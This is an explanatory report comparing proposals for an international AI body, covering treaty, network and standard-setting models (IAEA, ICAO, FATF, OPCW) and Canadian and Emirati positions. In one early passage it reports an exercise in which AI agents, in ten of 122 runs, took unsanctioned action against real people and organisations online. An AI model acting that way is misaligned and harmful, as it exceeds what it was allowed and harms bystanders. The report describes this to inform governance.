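# Proposals for an International AI Organisation: Canada, the UAE and Coalitions of Willing Countries

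## What international bodies can and cannot require of countries

Since 2023 several governments have proposed an international organisation for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most cite an existing body as a model, usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets rules for air travel, or the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which major economies coordinate financial regulation. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has called for a global coalition, and Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" similar to the FSB. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Groups of willing countries also signed declarations on testing and oversight that autumn.

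These plans differ considerably in what they would require of countries. International law generally binds a state only to what it has accepted, and much cooperation between governments creates no legal duty.

The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, but people use them over the internet from almost anywhere. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numerical values that make a trained model work, so anyone with enough computing power can copy and run the models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A country that keeps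 a dangerous ability out of its own companies' products may therefore face it in a foreign model within a year.

Failures can spread in the same way. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a cyber exercise that the institute's staff ran 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In ten runs, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations online. Turobov, Coyle and Harding add in *Moving beyond competition* that groups outside government can now use powerful models without much infrastructure of their own, which makes the security problem hard for one state to contain.

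### Political declarations

A declaration has the least legal weight of the four common forms of cooperation. Canada's justice department defines it as a generally non-binding text that sets out international principles and may have political or moral force. The drafting countries negotiate the wording, and any government that accepts it can usually join. A declaration creates no standing body, so there are no later votes and no common budget. A government that ignores its promise risks only embarrassment and criticism from the others.

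Finland and Norway led the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of September 2026, which the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries signed. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) summarises the signatories' aims as mandatory testing before release, common standards, incident reporting and a study of a possible new institution. The signatories could become a coalition of the willing, which is a group of countries that adopts common rules without waiting for all others to agree, but they would still have to write and adopt those rules.

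Standing organisations also issue texts without legal force, which lawyers call soft law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich economies, has an AI recommendation with 47 adherents, and the United Nations' cultural agency UNESCO has one that its members adopted by consensus. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that both address governments and place no legal obligation on technology companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts them with the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have all signed it, but it needs five ratifications to enter into force and binds only the countries that have ratified it.

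### Networks of national agencies

In a network, government offices with technical staff cooperate directly with each other. Computer security has worked this way for decades. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, incident-response teams multiplied in different countries and industries, and in 1990 they gained a common forum, FIRST, for exchanging information. Komaitis takes this as the pattern for AI, with expertise built close to where problems occur and then connected.

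National institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their mission statement covers research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries, and each commitment begins with the words "We plan". Because the statement contains no voting rule, common budget or penalty, each institute in effect relies on its own government's money, and members can do nothing without breaking a rule.

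The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice guidance, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full capabilities. It took the network about twenty months to produce and is only advisory. Members also continue to pursue their national interests. After talks in December 2025, the US standards agency NIST (2026) reported a "preliminary consensus" that matched much of its own work, and added that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

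### Standard-setting bodies without a treaty

Finance has a stronger arrangement, also without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the world's rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It began with a short paragraph in the declaration of the 1989 G7 summit in Paris, according to *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020*. The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations".

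FATF operates all year. Its 2019 mandate lists as members 36 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and Russia, and two regional bodies, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. The members' representatives meet at least three times a year, make decisions by consensus and choose whom to admit. To fund the budget, each member pays the same base fee plus a proportional amount under OECD rules.

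FATF's main instrument is government peer review, in which member countries examine and report on how each carries out agreed standards. FATF publishes the reviews, which cover results as well as laws, so a country with a good statute but no prosecutions can still do badly. A country with serious gaps then agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF adds it to a public "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.

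The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put the UAE on its grey list on 4 March 2022, following a peer review in 2020. It removed the UAE on 23 February 2024, after the country had carried out its action plan, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *UAE removed from the FATF grey list* (2024). The UAE had no seat of its own in FATF. By 2019, 205 jurisdictions had committed to standards that 38 members controlled, according to IFC Review's *FATF* (2019). A small group's rules can therefore spread widely, though the countries that adopt them later may have had little say in writing them.

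This pressure has limits. The FATF's *grey list* of 19 June 2026 includes Cameroon and Haiti, which still have work to do even though all their deadlines have expired. FATF responded by encouraging both to continue. It asks governments to take its findings into account when they weigh risks, but does not call for extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries. The list's effect depends largely on whether banks and other governments act on it. An AI body that published similar reports would need an audience that could withhold something from the countries concerned, such as contracts or market access.

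### How a voluntary standard becomes law

Banking provides the clearest example of a voluntary rule acquiring legal force. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) brings together central banks and bank supervisors, and considers the importance of a country's banking sector when admitting members. It decides by consensus. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel provides its secretariat, whose professional staff are mostly on loan from member institutions. Under its *Charter*, the Committee's decisions "do not have legal force".

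The Basel Committee's standards become binding in stages. The Committee publishes a draft and normally takes public comments for 90 days. Its members then agree on a final text and a deadline, and each country puts the standard into its own law through its usual rule-making. Banks must then comply because their national regulator can punish them. The country itself still has no international legal duty to follow the standard, and it may set stricter rules than the Basel minimum. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes that countries outside the Committee have widely adopted its standards.

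The same route could work for AI, with countries writing a common standard into their own laws. A common standard is a requirement or test method that several countries agree to apply in the same way. Suppose ten countries agreed on one test for whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, and each required by law that models pass it before sale. Developers would then have the same legal duty in all ten countries, without a treaty. The test would not be legally binding in a country that signed the agreement but never passed the law.

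Basel's members therefore review one another's rules, and the reviews have caused friction. NCAER's *Basel Committee at 50* reports that some jurisdictions were reluctant to engage because they feared a heavier burden on their banks, while others found the reviews too mechanical. The reviews also exposed ambiguities in the standards. Such ambiguities would probably be a worse problem in AI, where evaluators are still working out how to measure what a model can do.

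Once countries share a standard, they can agree to mutual recognition, under which a test or certificate accepted in one country is accepted in the others, as with a driving licence that is valid abroad. Komaitis wants an evaluation in London to be comparable with one in Nairobi, which is a precondition for mutual recognition. A Kenyan regulator would also have to accept the London result without repeating the evaluation. To do so, the regulator would have to trust the London laboratory, and Kenyan law would have to permit it.

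### Treaty organisations

A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding under international law. Many treaties create no organisation, but some set up a permanent body with its own staff and powers, as the founding treaties of the IAEA and ICAO did. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague is among the strongest of these bodies, so its rules help show how much power states have been willing to give an international body.

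Every state that ratifies the Chemical Weapons Convention becomes a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the other members cannot expel it. Each member has one vote in the Conference, the assembly of all members. On matters of substance, members first seek consensus. If they still disagree after a 24-hour delay, a two-thirds majority of those voting decides. Members must also share the organisation's costs, which the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) divides by the United Nations formula, adjusted for differences in membership. A state that falls two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote.

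The Convention also lets any member demand an inspection of any site on another member's territory, a right that no informal body could grant. The inspection team can arrive in the country with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty.

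Penalties under the Chemical Weapons Convention are limited. Under Article XII, the Conference of member states may suspend a member's rights, recommend collective measures to the other members, or take a grave case to the United Nations, but it cannot fine a government or send troops. A state may also leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

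Syria is the only member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to have lost its rights as a punishment. It joined in 2013 and declared 26 chemical weapons locations, but the OPCW has reason to believe that there were about 100 more. After findings that Syrian forces had used poison gas, members voted in 2021 to suspend the country's rights. According to the Oman Observer, 87 countries voted in favour, 15 voted against, including Russia and China, and 34 abstained. Either Russia or China could have blocked the decision if it had required consensus.

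L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension of Syria's voting rights "largely symbolic", and later events support that. The Assad government was still suspended when it fell in 2024. Inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets only after the new government opened the sites, and the Executive Council restored Syria's vote in July 2026, as Newsday reported. Even a treaty with inspection rights did not force a determined government to disclose everything it had.

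### How the job settles the form

An international AI organisation could have any of several jobs, which require very different things of governments. The table gives the least demanding arrangement that could plausibly do each job.

| Job | What countries must supply | Lightest workable form |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Experts and a mandate to report | A network, or a panel under a UN resolution |
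| Set standards | Regulators who will write the result into national law | A standard-setting body without a treaty |
| Test models | Access to the models, by consent or under national law | A network of national agencies |
| Inspect sites abroad | A right of entry that the host cannot withdraw at will | A treaty organisation |
| Respond to emergencies | Contact points and warnings, or a duty to act | A network for warnings, a treaty for duties |
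| Share benefits | Money, equipment, training or computing power | A declaration for pledges, a treaty for compulsory payments |

Scientific assessment is the easiest function for countries to agree on, because a government can accept a report without changing its policies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Commission on Frontier AI, with the UN's climate science panel as one model. Its experts would assess matters such as dangerous capabilities and the effects of regulation. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI by resolution in August 2025, without a treaty.

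Testing and inspection require different powers. A national institute can test a model if the developer hands it over voluntarily or domestic law compels the developer to do so, and a network can then compare the results. Komaitis lists controlled access to models among the things that evaluators need, but a network cannot obtain it from an unwilling company in another country, which weakens the case for relying on networks. FATF's assessors make on-site visits without a treaty, but countries have no legal duty to let them in. Inspectors need a government's binding consent in advance to enter a data centre over its later objection.

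FIRST's members can warn one another about a software flaw relying on habit and trust, but states accept fixed deadlines for responding to an emergency only in a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when a member asks for help after an attack, the Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and normally finish it within another 72. The Executive Council then has 24 hours to meet and another 24 to decide on assistance by simple majority.

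*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that soft law can build shared habits and momentum towards binding agreements. The financial bodies suggest that soft law need not lead to a treaty. FATF began as a temporary task force, had its mandate renewed several times and became permanent in 2020 without one. Its rules gained force through national law and public pressure.

Much of the difficulty with the nuclear model is that the IAEA does so many jobs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that supporters of the model want to copy the agency's work on safe use, standards, research, inspection and cooperation. Many of the studies it covers conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake, and that AI may end up with several overlapping bodies. Governments could get scientific reports and common tests fairly soon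 through bodies that need no ratification, but inspection would have to wait for a treaty that the countries with the most advanced AI companies were willing to join.

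## 2023 and 2024: the first proposals borrow from nuclear, aviation and climate bodies

Calls for an international AI body multiplied in the spring of 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. On 22 May, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It predicts that projects to build superintelligence, meaning future AI that would far exceed human experts, will eventually need "something like an IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency). An international authority would inspect systems above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could build models below the threshold without licences or audits. The authority would deal with threats to human survival and leave other questions, such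 as what an AI may say, to each country.

The United Nations took up the idea within weeks, and the UAE had already called for a coalition in May. On 12 June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He valued the nuclear agency's expertise and regulatory functions, though he called those functions limited. He noted in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* that only member states could create such a body.

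On 18 July, the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) added ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, to the list of possible models for an AI body. He also said AI would be hard to govern because the public could already use powerful AI models, AI tools could cross borders "leaving very little trace", and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

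### Seven kinds of institution

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, September 2023), a review for what is now the Institute for Law and AI, examined 49 proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven models by function. The table gives an example of each model and a difficulty that the review reports.

| Function | Existing body often cited | Proposal for AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
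| Build scientific consensus | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI | Little settled research, and companies hold much of the data |
| Build political consensus | OECD, G7, G20 | International forum on AI policy | Broad membership tends to produce weak agreements |
| Coordinate rules | ICAO, FATF | Certification of national AI oversight | Standards may lag behind the technology |
| Enforce limits | IAEA | International AI Safety Agency | States may refuse such close oversight |
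| Keep stability and respond to emergencies | FSB | Geotechnology Stability Board | The response may come too late |
| Do joint research | CERN | AI Safety Project | Outside researchers need access to companies' models |
| Share benefits | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative | Sharing may spread dangerous abilities |

The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board three years before Canada suggested a body with a similar name. In 2023, Maas and Villalobos found few proposals of this kind and few criticisms of them. Most of the debate was about enforcement, for which many writers wanted some form of "IAEA for AI".

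Three of the seven examples come from *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which Lewis Ho and ten co-authors published in July 2023. Several of the eleven worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The paper proposes four institutions, of which the Commission on Frontier AI would be the least intrusive. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres.

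The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced systems and provide them to countries that the market serves poorly. Governments could also offer membership as a reward for accepting stricter rules. The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse.

Ho and his co-authors were cautious about all four. Poorer countries often lack the infrastructure and training to benefit from a model even when they obtain one, so the Collaborative might be a weak form of development aid. It would also have to distribute general-purpose technology without spreading its dangerous uses. Neither the Collaborative nor the Governance Organization exists in the form they described.

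### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The IAEA verifies that countries keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Most countries accept these checks, known as safeguards, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The process has four main steps:

1. The country declares its nuclear material and gives the agency design information about the facilities that handle it.
2. Each facility keeps accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains, and the government reports the figures to the agency.
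3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself. They count and weigh items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits.
4. If the agency's 35-member board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Nuclear material accounting works because the amount of material needed for a bomb depends on physics. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough that someone could make one, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy should worry them.

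In North Korea, the accounting worked better than the enforcement. Samples that inspectors took in 1992 did not match the country's declaration, and North Korea refused the inspectors access to two further sites. The board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993, but North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Accounts also reveal little about material a country never declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned of secret nuclear sites in Iraq, and in 1997 the IAEA's members agreed on an Additional Protocol that strengthened verification. The agency had opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and gained its leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the 1968 treaty. Critics whom Maas and Villalobos cite doubt that AI allows so much time.

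### Whether AI has anything like plutonium to count

A thief or a hostile government would want a model's weights, but weights are a poor basis for nuclear-style accounting. Copying them leaves the original intact, unlike stealing plutonium, which reduces the stock, so an inspector could find every declared file in place after a theft.

Most proposals would therefore measure computing power. OpenAI hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make an international authority workable. Specialised AI chips are physical objects, and only a few countries can make them. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest exploring a register recording each chip's owner under a unique hardware number. Inspectors could check such a register against the chips installed in a data centre, much as nuclear inspectors check accounts against fuel rods.

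Inspectors would learn less about danger from counting chips than from counting plutonium. The same chips can train a frontier model, run a customer-service chatbot or process medical images, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips had computed. Companies would regard much of that as a trade secret. Ho and his co-authors suggest that automated monitoring might allow closer checks on large training runs without revealing the details, but governments would have to negotiate the method first.

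The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance also keeps falling, by about tenfold every two years according to estimates cited in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later. A fixed threshold would catch the largest projects in its first years and miss equally capable ones afterwards. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a small data centre could use a stolen model without reaching the threshold. Counting chips could give warning of new frontier models, but it could not account for all the dangerous ones.

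The political difference between nuclear and AI inspections is at least as large. IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would have to begin with the leading powers, because their companies build the frontier models. Trager and colleagues note that the five permanent members of the Security Council all want to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Their interests in regulating AI diverge more, although all five would want to prevent a global catastrophe and stop smaller actors from using AI to threaten them. Each might also suspect that rivals would use inspections to learn its companies' secrets, as some states are thought to have done through the IAEA.

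Some critics would borrow a different part of the IAEA's work. Stewart, whose argument Maas and Villalobos summarise, says that nobody can safeguard AI systems the way inspectors safeguard nuclear material. He prefers the model of the agency's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. This approach would not search for hidden activity, but it would avoid having to decide what to count.

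Governments have not created an inspection agency for AI. In September 2024, an advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set up in 2023 recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but no agency for the time being. Two years later, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models still asked only for a study of a possible new institution.

### How aviation keeps unsafe countries' airlines out

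ICAO relies on national regulators for most of its work. Under its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, it adopts minimum standards for international civil aviation, which its 193 members put into their own law. National authorities, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, rather than ICAO, then certify aircraft and license crews. Members must recognise one another's certificates if these meet the minimum standards.

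Because this recognition depends on trust, ICAO audits the national authorities. Its auditors examine each country's aviation law and operating rules, and whether officials actually license operators properly and resolve safety problems. ICAO then publishes the country's level of compliance. When auditors find that a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft properly, they can record a "Significant Safety Concern".

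ICAO cannot ground an airline, but Trager and colleagues explain that other countries impose penalties. The FAA assesses for itself whether another country's aviation authority meets ICAO standards, and if it does not, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. An airline that wants to serve these markets therefore has a strong reason to press its own government to meet the standards.

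Countries can also act without waiting for an audit. Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt in 2015, after a charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai desert. ICAO itself often helps the country recover. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses.

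The closest AI equivalent of an airworthiness certificate would be a national regulator's finding that a model had passed agreed tests before release. Other countries' regulators could check the finding by repeating the tests, if the developer gave them access. Such a system is easier to imagine than a nuclear-style inventory because nobody would have to find every copy of the model.

The tests are much weaker than those in aviation. Engineers can calculate the loads a wing must bear, but AI evaluators are still writing basic guidance on how to compare results. A certified AI model is also easier to change than a certified aircraft. Customers can train the model further or connect it to software that lets it act, and Trager and colleagues warn that such additions can transform its capabilities. A certificate might have to lapse whenever someone changed the model substantially.

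Refusing access would also be harder with AI than with aircraft, which have to land in full view of the authorities at airports the host country controls. A government can order a company to block its AI service or forbid businesses to buy it, but it cannot keep out an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. ICAO's audits of national regulators would transfer to AI better than its sanction of refusing access.

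### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues wrote the most detailed early proposal modelled on aviation. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own AI law) rather than companies or models. Three of the twelve authors, Robert Trager, Allison Carnegie and Lewis Ho, had also worked on *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, and the new plan adds detail on how that paper's Governance Organization might obtain compliance.

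The organisation would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators. Each country would then write them into law and enforce them against its own companies. In the version that the authors sketch, a country would license three things:

- the development and release of models that take more than a set amount of computation to train, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations;
- the companies that train such models, which would have to show that their systems were secure;
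- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects.

The organisation would assess whether a country had adopted the required laws and could enforce them reliably. A small country that could not afford a technical agency could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would keep the power to punish them. Countries with advanced AI companies would do their own monitoring, so international staff would not need to see the most sensitive work.

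Trade restrictions would penalise uncertified jurisdictions. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from these jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to them. The proposal cites a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

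An optional, stronger version of the plan would make punishment automatic. Punishing a country usually also harms the country that does it, so each government hopes that another will act. Under this version, a country would have to put the trade restrictions into its own law before it could gain a certificate, and governments would need a joint decision to prevent punishment. The authors admit that this version would be harder to launch. If one of the largest markets left, others might follow, and the rule could collapse.

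The import ban is the weakest part of the plan. Customs officers can find out which airline owns a plane, but they would struggle to show which model helped to design a car or write the software in a washing machine. A ban on AI services themselves would be simpler to apply, though it would cover less trade. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export-control systems would have to develop further.

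The plan also depends on who joins. The FAA's decisions matter abroad because foreign airlines want American passengers. In AI, the leading developers are based in the largest markets. If the United States and China stayed out, certified countries that applied the ban would lose access to most of the best models, which would considerably harm their own businesses.

Trager and colleagues exclude from their plan any AI system that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, because they expect agreement on those to take longer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that similar exemptions for defence and national security recur in the laws of the countries and territories it studies. The exclusion makes the plan easier to fit to existing law, but a government could escape the standards by developing a dangerous model itself.

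No organisation certifies countries' AI oversight in this way. Researchers still cite the plan, for example in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional safety treaty. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment in 2023, but they did not offer to lift the restrictions in return for better AI regulation.

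### The climate panel and CERN

The IPCC assesses published research but does none of its own, and it has no power over any country's emissions. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Government representatives then review the key documents line by line with scientists and approve them by consensus, so their governments cannot easily dismiss the text later. Any change must agree with the underlying scientific report.

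An AI panel could copy the IPCC's procedure, but it would have less to assess. Researchers had carried out international climate assessments for almost two decades before governments set up the IPCC. Climate scientists can also measure temperatures and ice without a company's permission, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the developers. Ho and his co-authors feared that, without a mature scientific discipline to restrain them, governments might nominate experts for political reasons. Other researchers proposed a full assessment every three years and quick reports on urgent questions, which would suit a fast-moving field better than the IPCC's longer cycle.

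This idea has come closest to being carried out. The UN's scientific panel on AI has the same basic task, although it began with much less research to draw on.

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a model for joint research. Its member states share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ widely. LAION, a group that promotes open AI research, wanted a publicly overseen computing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips. The researcher Andrea Miotti proposed an international consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility, and a moratorium on large projects elsewhere. His plan has more in common with the American proposal of 1946 for an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities than with CERN, which has no authority over other laboratories.

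The comparison with CERN is reasonable for expensive research that can be shared openly, but it is weaker on access. No private company owned better accelerators than CERN, whereas an international AI laboratory would probably need models from the companies whose systems it was meant to make safer. Those companies might refuse for fear that their models would be copied. The laboratory could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Governments have so far preferred to link their national testing institutes, which share methods but keep their own staff and computers.

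### The case against a new central body

Roberts, Hine and two colleagues made the most direct objection in *Global AI governance* (2024), arguing that ambitious plans for new institutions did not fit the political conditions of the time. Governments regard AI as a source of military and economic advantage, so they distrust one another's intentions. A Chinese delegate told the Security Council's first AI debate that American export controls were damaging the prospects for cooperation. International organisations were also struggling with overlapping mandates and more members than their founders had expected.

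Roberts and colleagues considered an IAEA for AI unworkable. It would need unprecedented powers to deal with so many uses of the technology, including access to private companies' work, and the companies would have strong commercial reasons to try to influence it. Roberts's team thought smaller bodies modelled on the IPCC or CERN were more realistic, but each new body could weaken the authority of the others. They also pointed out that the IAEA developed amid wide agreement that nuclear weapons threatened human existence, but governments had reached no such agreement about AI.

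They preferred to strengthen what they call a regime complex, a loose set of institutions that each handle part of the same problem. The institutions would share information, agree on who does what and work towards common goals set by experts. The OECD could provide the expertise at first, with rankings and indicators that let countries compare their performance. Some states might ignore its work because they question the legitimacy of a mainly European organisation. The more representative G20 could therefore commission specific projects from the OECD, as it had done on international tax.

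Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as their main precedent. After the Copenhagen summit of 2009 failed to produce a strong global agreement, governments did more to encourage action by cities, companies and individual countries. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that countries compete more directly over AI and that some participants in climate policy have broken their promises.

The paper's own evidence also gives reason to doubt that the alternative, better coordination, would persuade governments to act on the principles they endorse. Fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's AI recommendation in 2021 had worked with the organisation to apply its policy tools by early 2023. All G20 members endorsed fairness in AI, but they interpreted it differently. The European Union moved to ban some facial recognition, while China permitted systems that recognise ethnicity.

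Maas and Villalobos had already given the main argument for new institutions, that they might respond better to the novelty and high stakes of advanced AI. But they shared some of the later doubts, and warned that proposals based on bodies founded decades ago often underestimate how much world politics has changed. Trager and colleagues avoid part of this problem by proposing an organisation that would not need a treaty and could start with a small group of countries. They concede that outsiders might then see its standards as less legitimate.

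Governments have since both consolidated existing bodies and created new ones. In July 2024 the OECD absorbed the work of the Global Partnership on AI, a separate body founded in 2020 that had made little progress on common rules. This reduced the overlap that worried Roberts and colleagues. The new bodies include the UN panel and WAICO. WAICO's creation suggests that rivalry does not always prevent new organisations, because it can give a major power a reason to lead one.

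## The UAE's calls for a global coalition, 2023 to 2026

The UAE called for international oversight of AI in May 2023, a few days before OpenAI published its proposal for an authority like the IAEA. Emirati officials have raised the subject many times since, but their main public statements up to November 2026 make only a general call for countries to act together. None describes an organisation with members, powers and a legal basis. Meanwhile, the UAE's own AI industry has become closely tied to the United States.

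### The call of May 2023

Omar Al Olama, who became the world's first AI minister in 2017, called for a global coalition at a forum run by the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. According to Warner's *UAE calls for global coalition to police artificial intelligence*, Al Olama compared AI with uranium. If a country enriches uranium to weapons grade, he said, "whether they disclose or not, the world knows", because systems exist to detect it. He wanted "the same level of rigour, the same level of oversight on AI".

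Al Olama argued that a small country cannot protect itself alone. Even if the UAE had the best safeguards on Earth, its people would still be affected if AI went wrong in China, the United States or Britain. He also thought that governments should not wait while company heads such as Sam Altman, who had testified to the US Senate that week, worked out a plan with lawmakers.

The comparison with uranium overstates how well nuclear inspections work, since inspectors missed Iraq's secret sites before 1991. Al Olama also did not identify anything in AI that inspectors could measure as they measure enrichment. He did not name a body to do the monitoring, say which countries would belong or mention a treaty.

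The words "global coalition" are Warner's summary and do not occur in Al Olama's quoted remarks. The phrase "coalition of the willing" does not seem to appear in Emirati statements on AI. It would fit Al Olama's argument poorly, because the three countries he named as possible sources of harm include the two superpowers, and a group without those two would leave most of the danger he described.

His later remarks kept the international aim but moved away from the nuclear comparison. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he said that countries could not regulate AI in isolation and that officials needed to understand the technology first, according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister* (2024). Nuclear safeguards start with the nuclear material, but at a Dubai conference on generative AI he urged governments to focus on how people use AI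 instead of on the technology, according to Gulf News' *Ethics around Artificial Intelligence should reflect diverse beliefs, UAE minister says*.

### The cabinet policy of October 2024

On 28 October 2024, the UAE cabinet approved an official position on AI for use in foreign policy. Al Olama's office had written it with that of Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology. International cooperation on AI thus became government policy, where before it had mostly been one minister's theme. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy* (2024) sets out five commitments:

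- to take part in international forums that shape future standards;
- to press for transparency and built-in checkpoints in AI tools, so that governments can enforce ethical standards;
- to support international alliances for governing, securing and developing AI;
- to back international rules under which a country must account for building AI tools that might be harmful or destabilising;
- to encourage joint research that promotes peace and stability.

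The commitment on accountability is the most ambitious. Most proposals for frontier AI put duties on companies and leave governments to enforce them, but this commitment would make a state answerable for what it develops. States would probably have to accept such a duty in a treaty, but the announcement mentions no treaty, court, inspectorate or penalty. The commitment to "alliances", in the plural, leaves the UAE free to join several groups at once.

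The policy also has a commercial purpose. The UAE Government says it aims to strengthen its position as a global leader in AI, expand its role as a hub for innovation and diversify its economy. It also wants to lead international efforts on AI governance. It cites its membership of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group as evidence of its commitment to safety. The group's members support the voluntary principles and code of conduct that the G7 agreed for AI developers.

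Sharaf described the security problem more fully in Geneva in March 2025, in remarks quoted in The National's *World must ensure AI weapons do not fall into wrong hands* (2025). He said governments could once separate civilian technology from military technology and assume that only states would own the military kind. Now almost everything was becoming "a dual-use technology", with civilian and military uses, he added, and a divided world could struggle to set standards. If he is right, plans that cover only civilian AI, such as the one by Trager and colleagues, have a serious gap. But closing it would make agreement harder, because governments are least willing to let outsiders examine their military systems.

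### The Geneva speech of July 2026

At the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, Al Olama came closest to naming an institution. He told delegates that AI could become tyrannical unless it was accessible to "the many ... not just the few", The National reported. He wanted technological infrastructure spread worldwide and an independent judiciary "to ensure that institutions like the UN can shape the future of AI".

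An AI court would be new among the main proposals, most of which concern standards, testing or inspection. It could, for example, decide whether a state was responsible for harm its AI had done abroad, which would help enforce the accountability in the 2024 policy. The published accounts of the speech contain no details of who would appoint the judges, what law they would apply or who could bring a case. International courts can generally hear cases only against states that have accepted their jurisdiction, so the countries with the most powerful AI companies could choose not to join.

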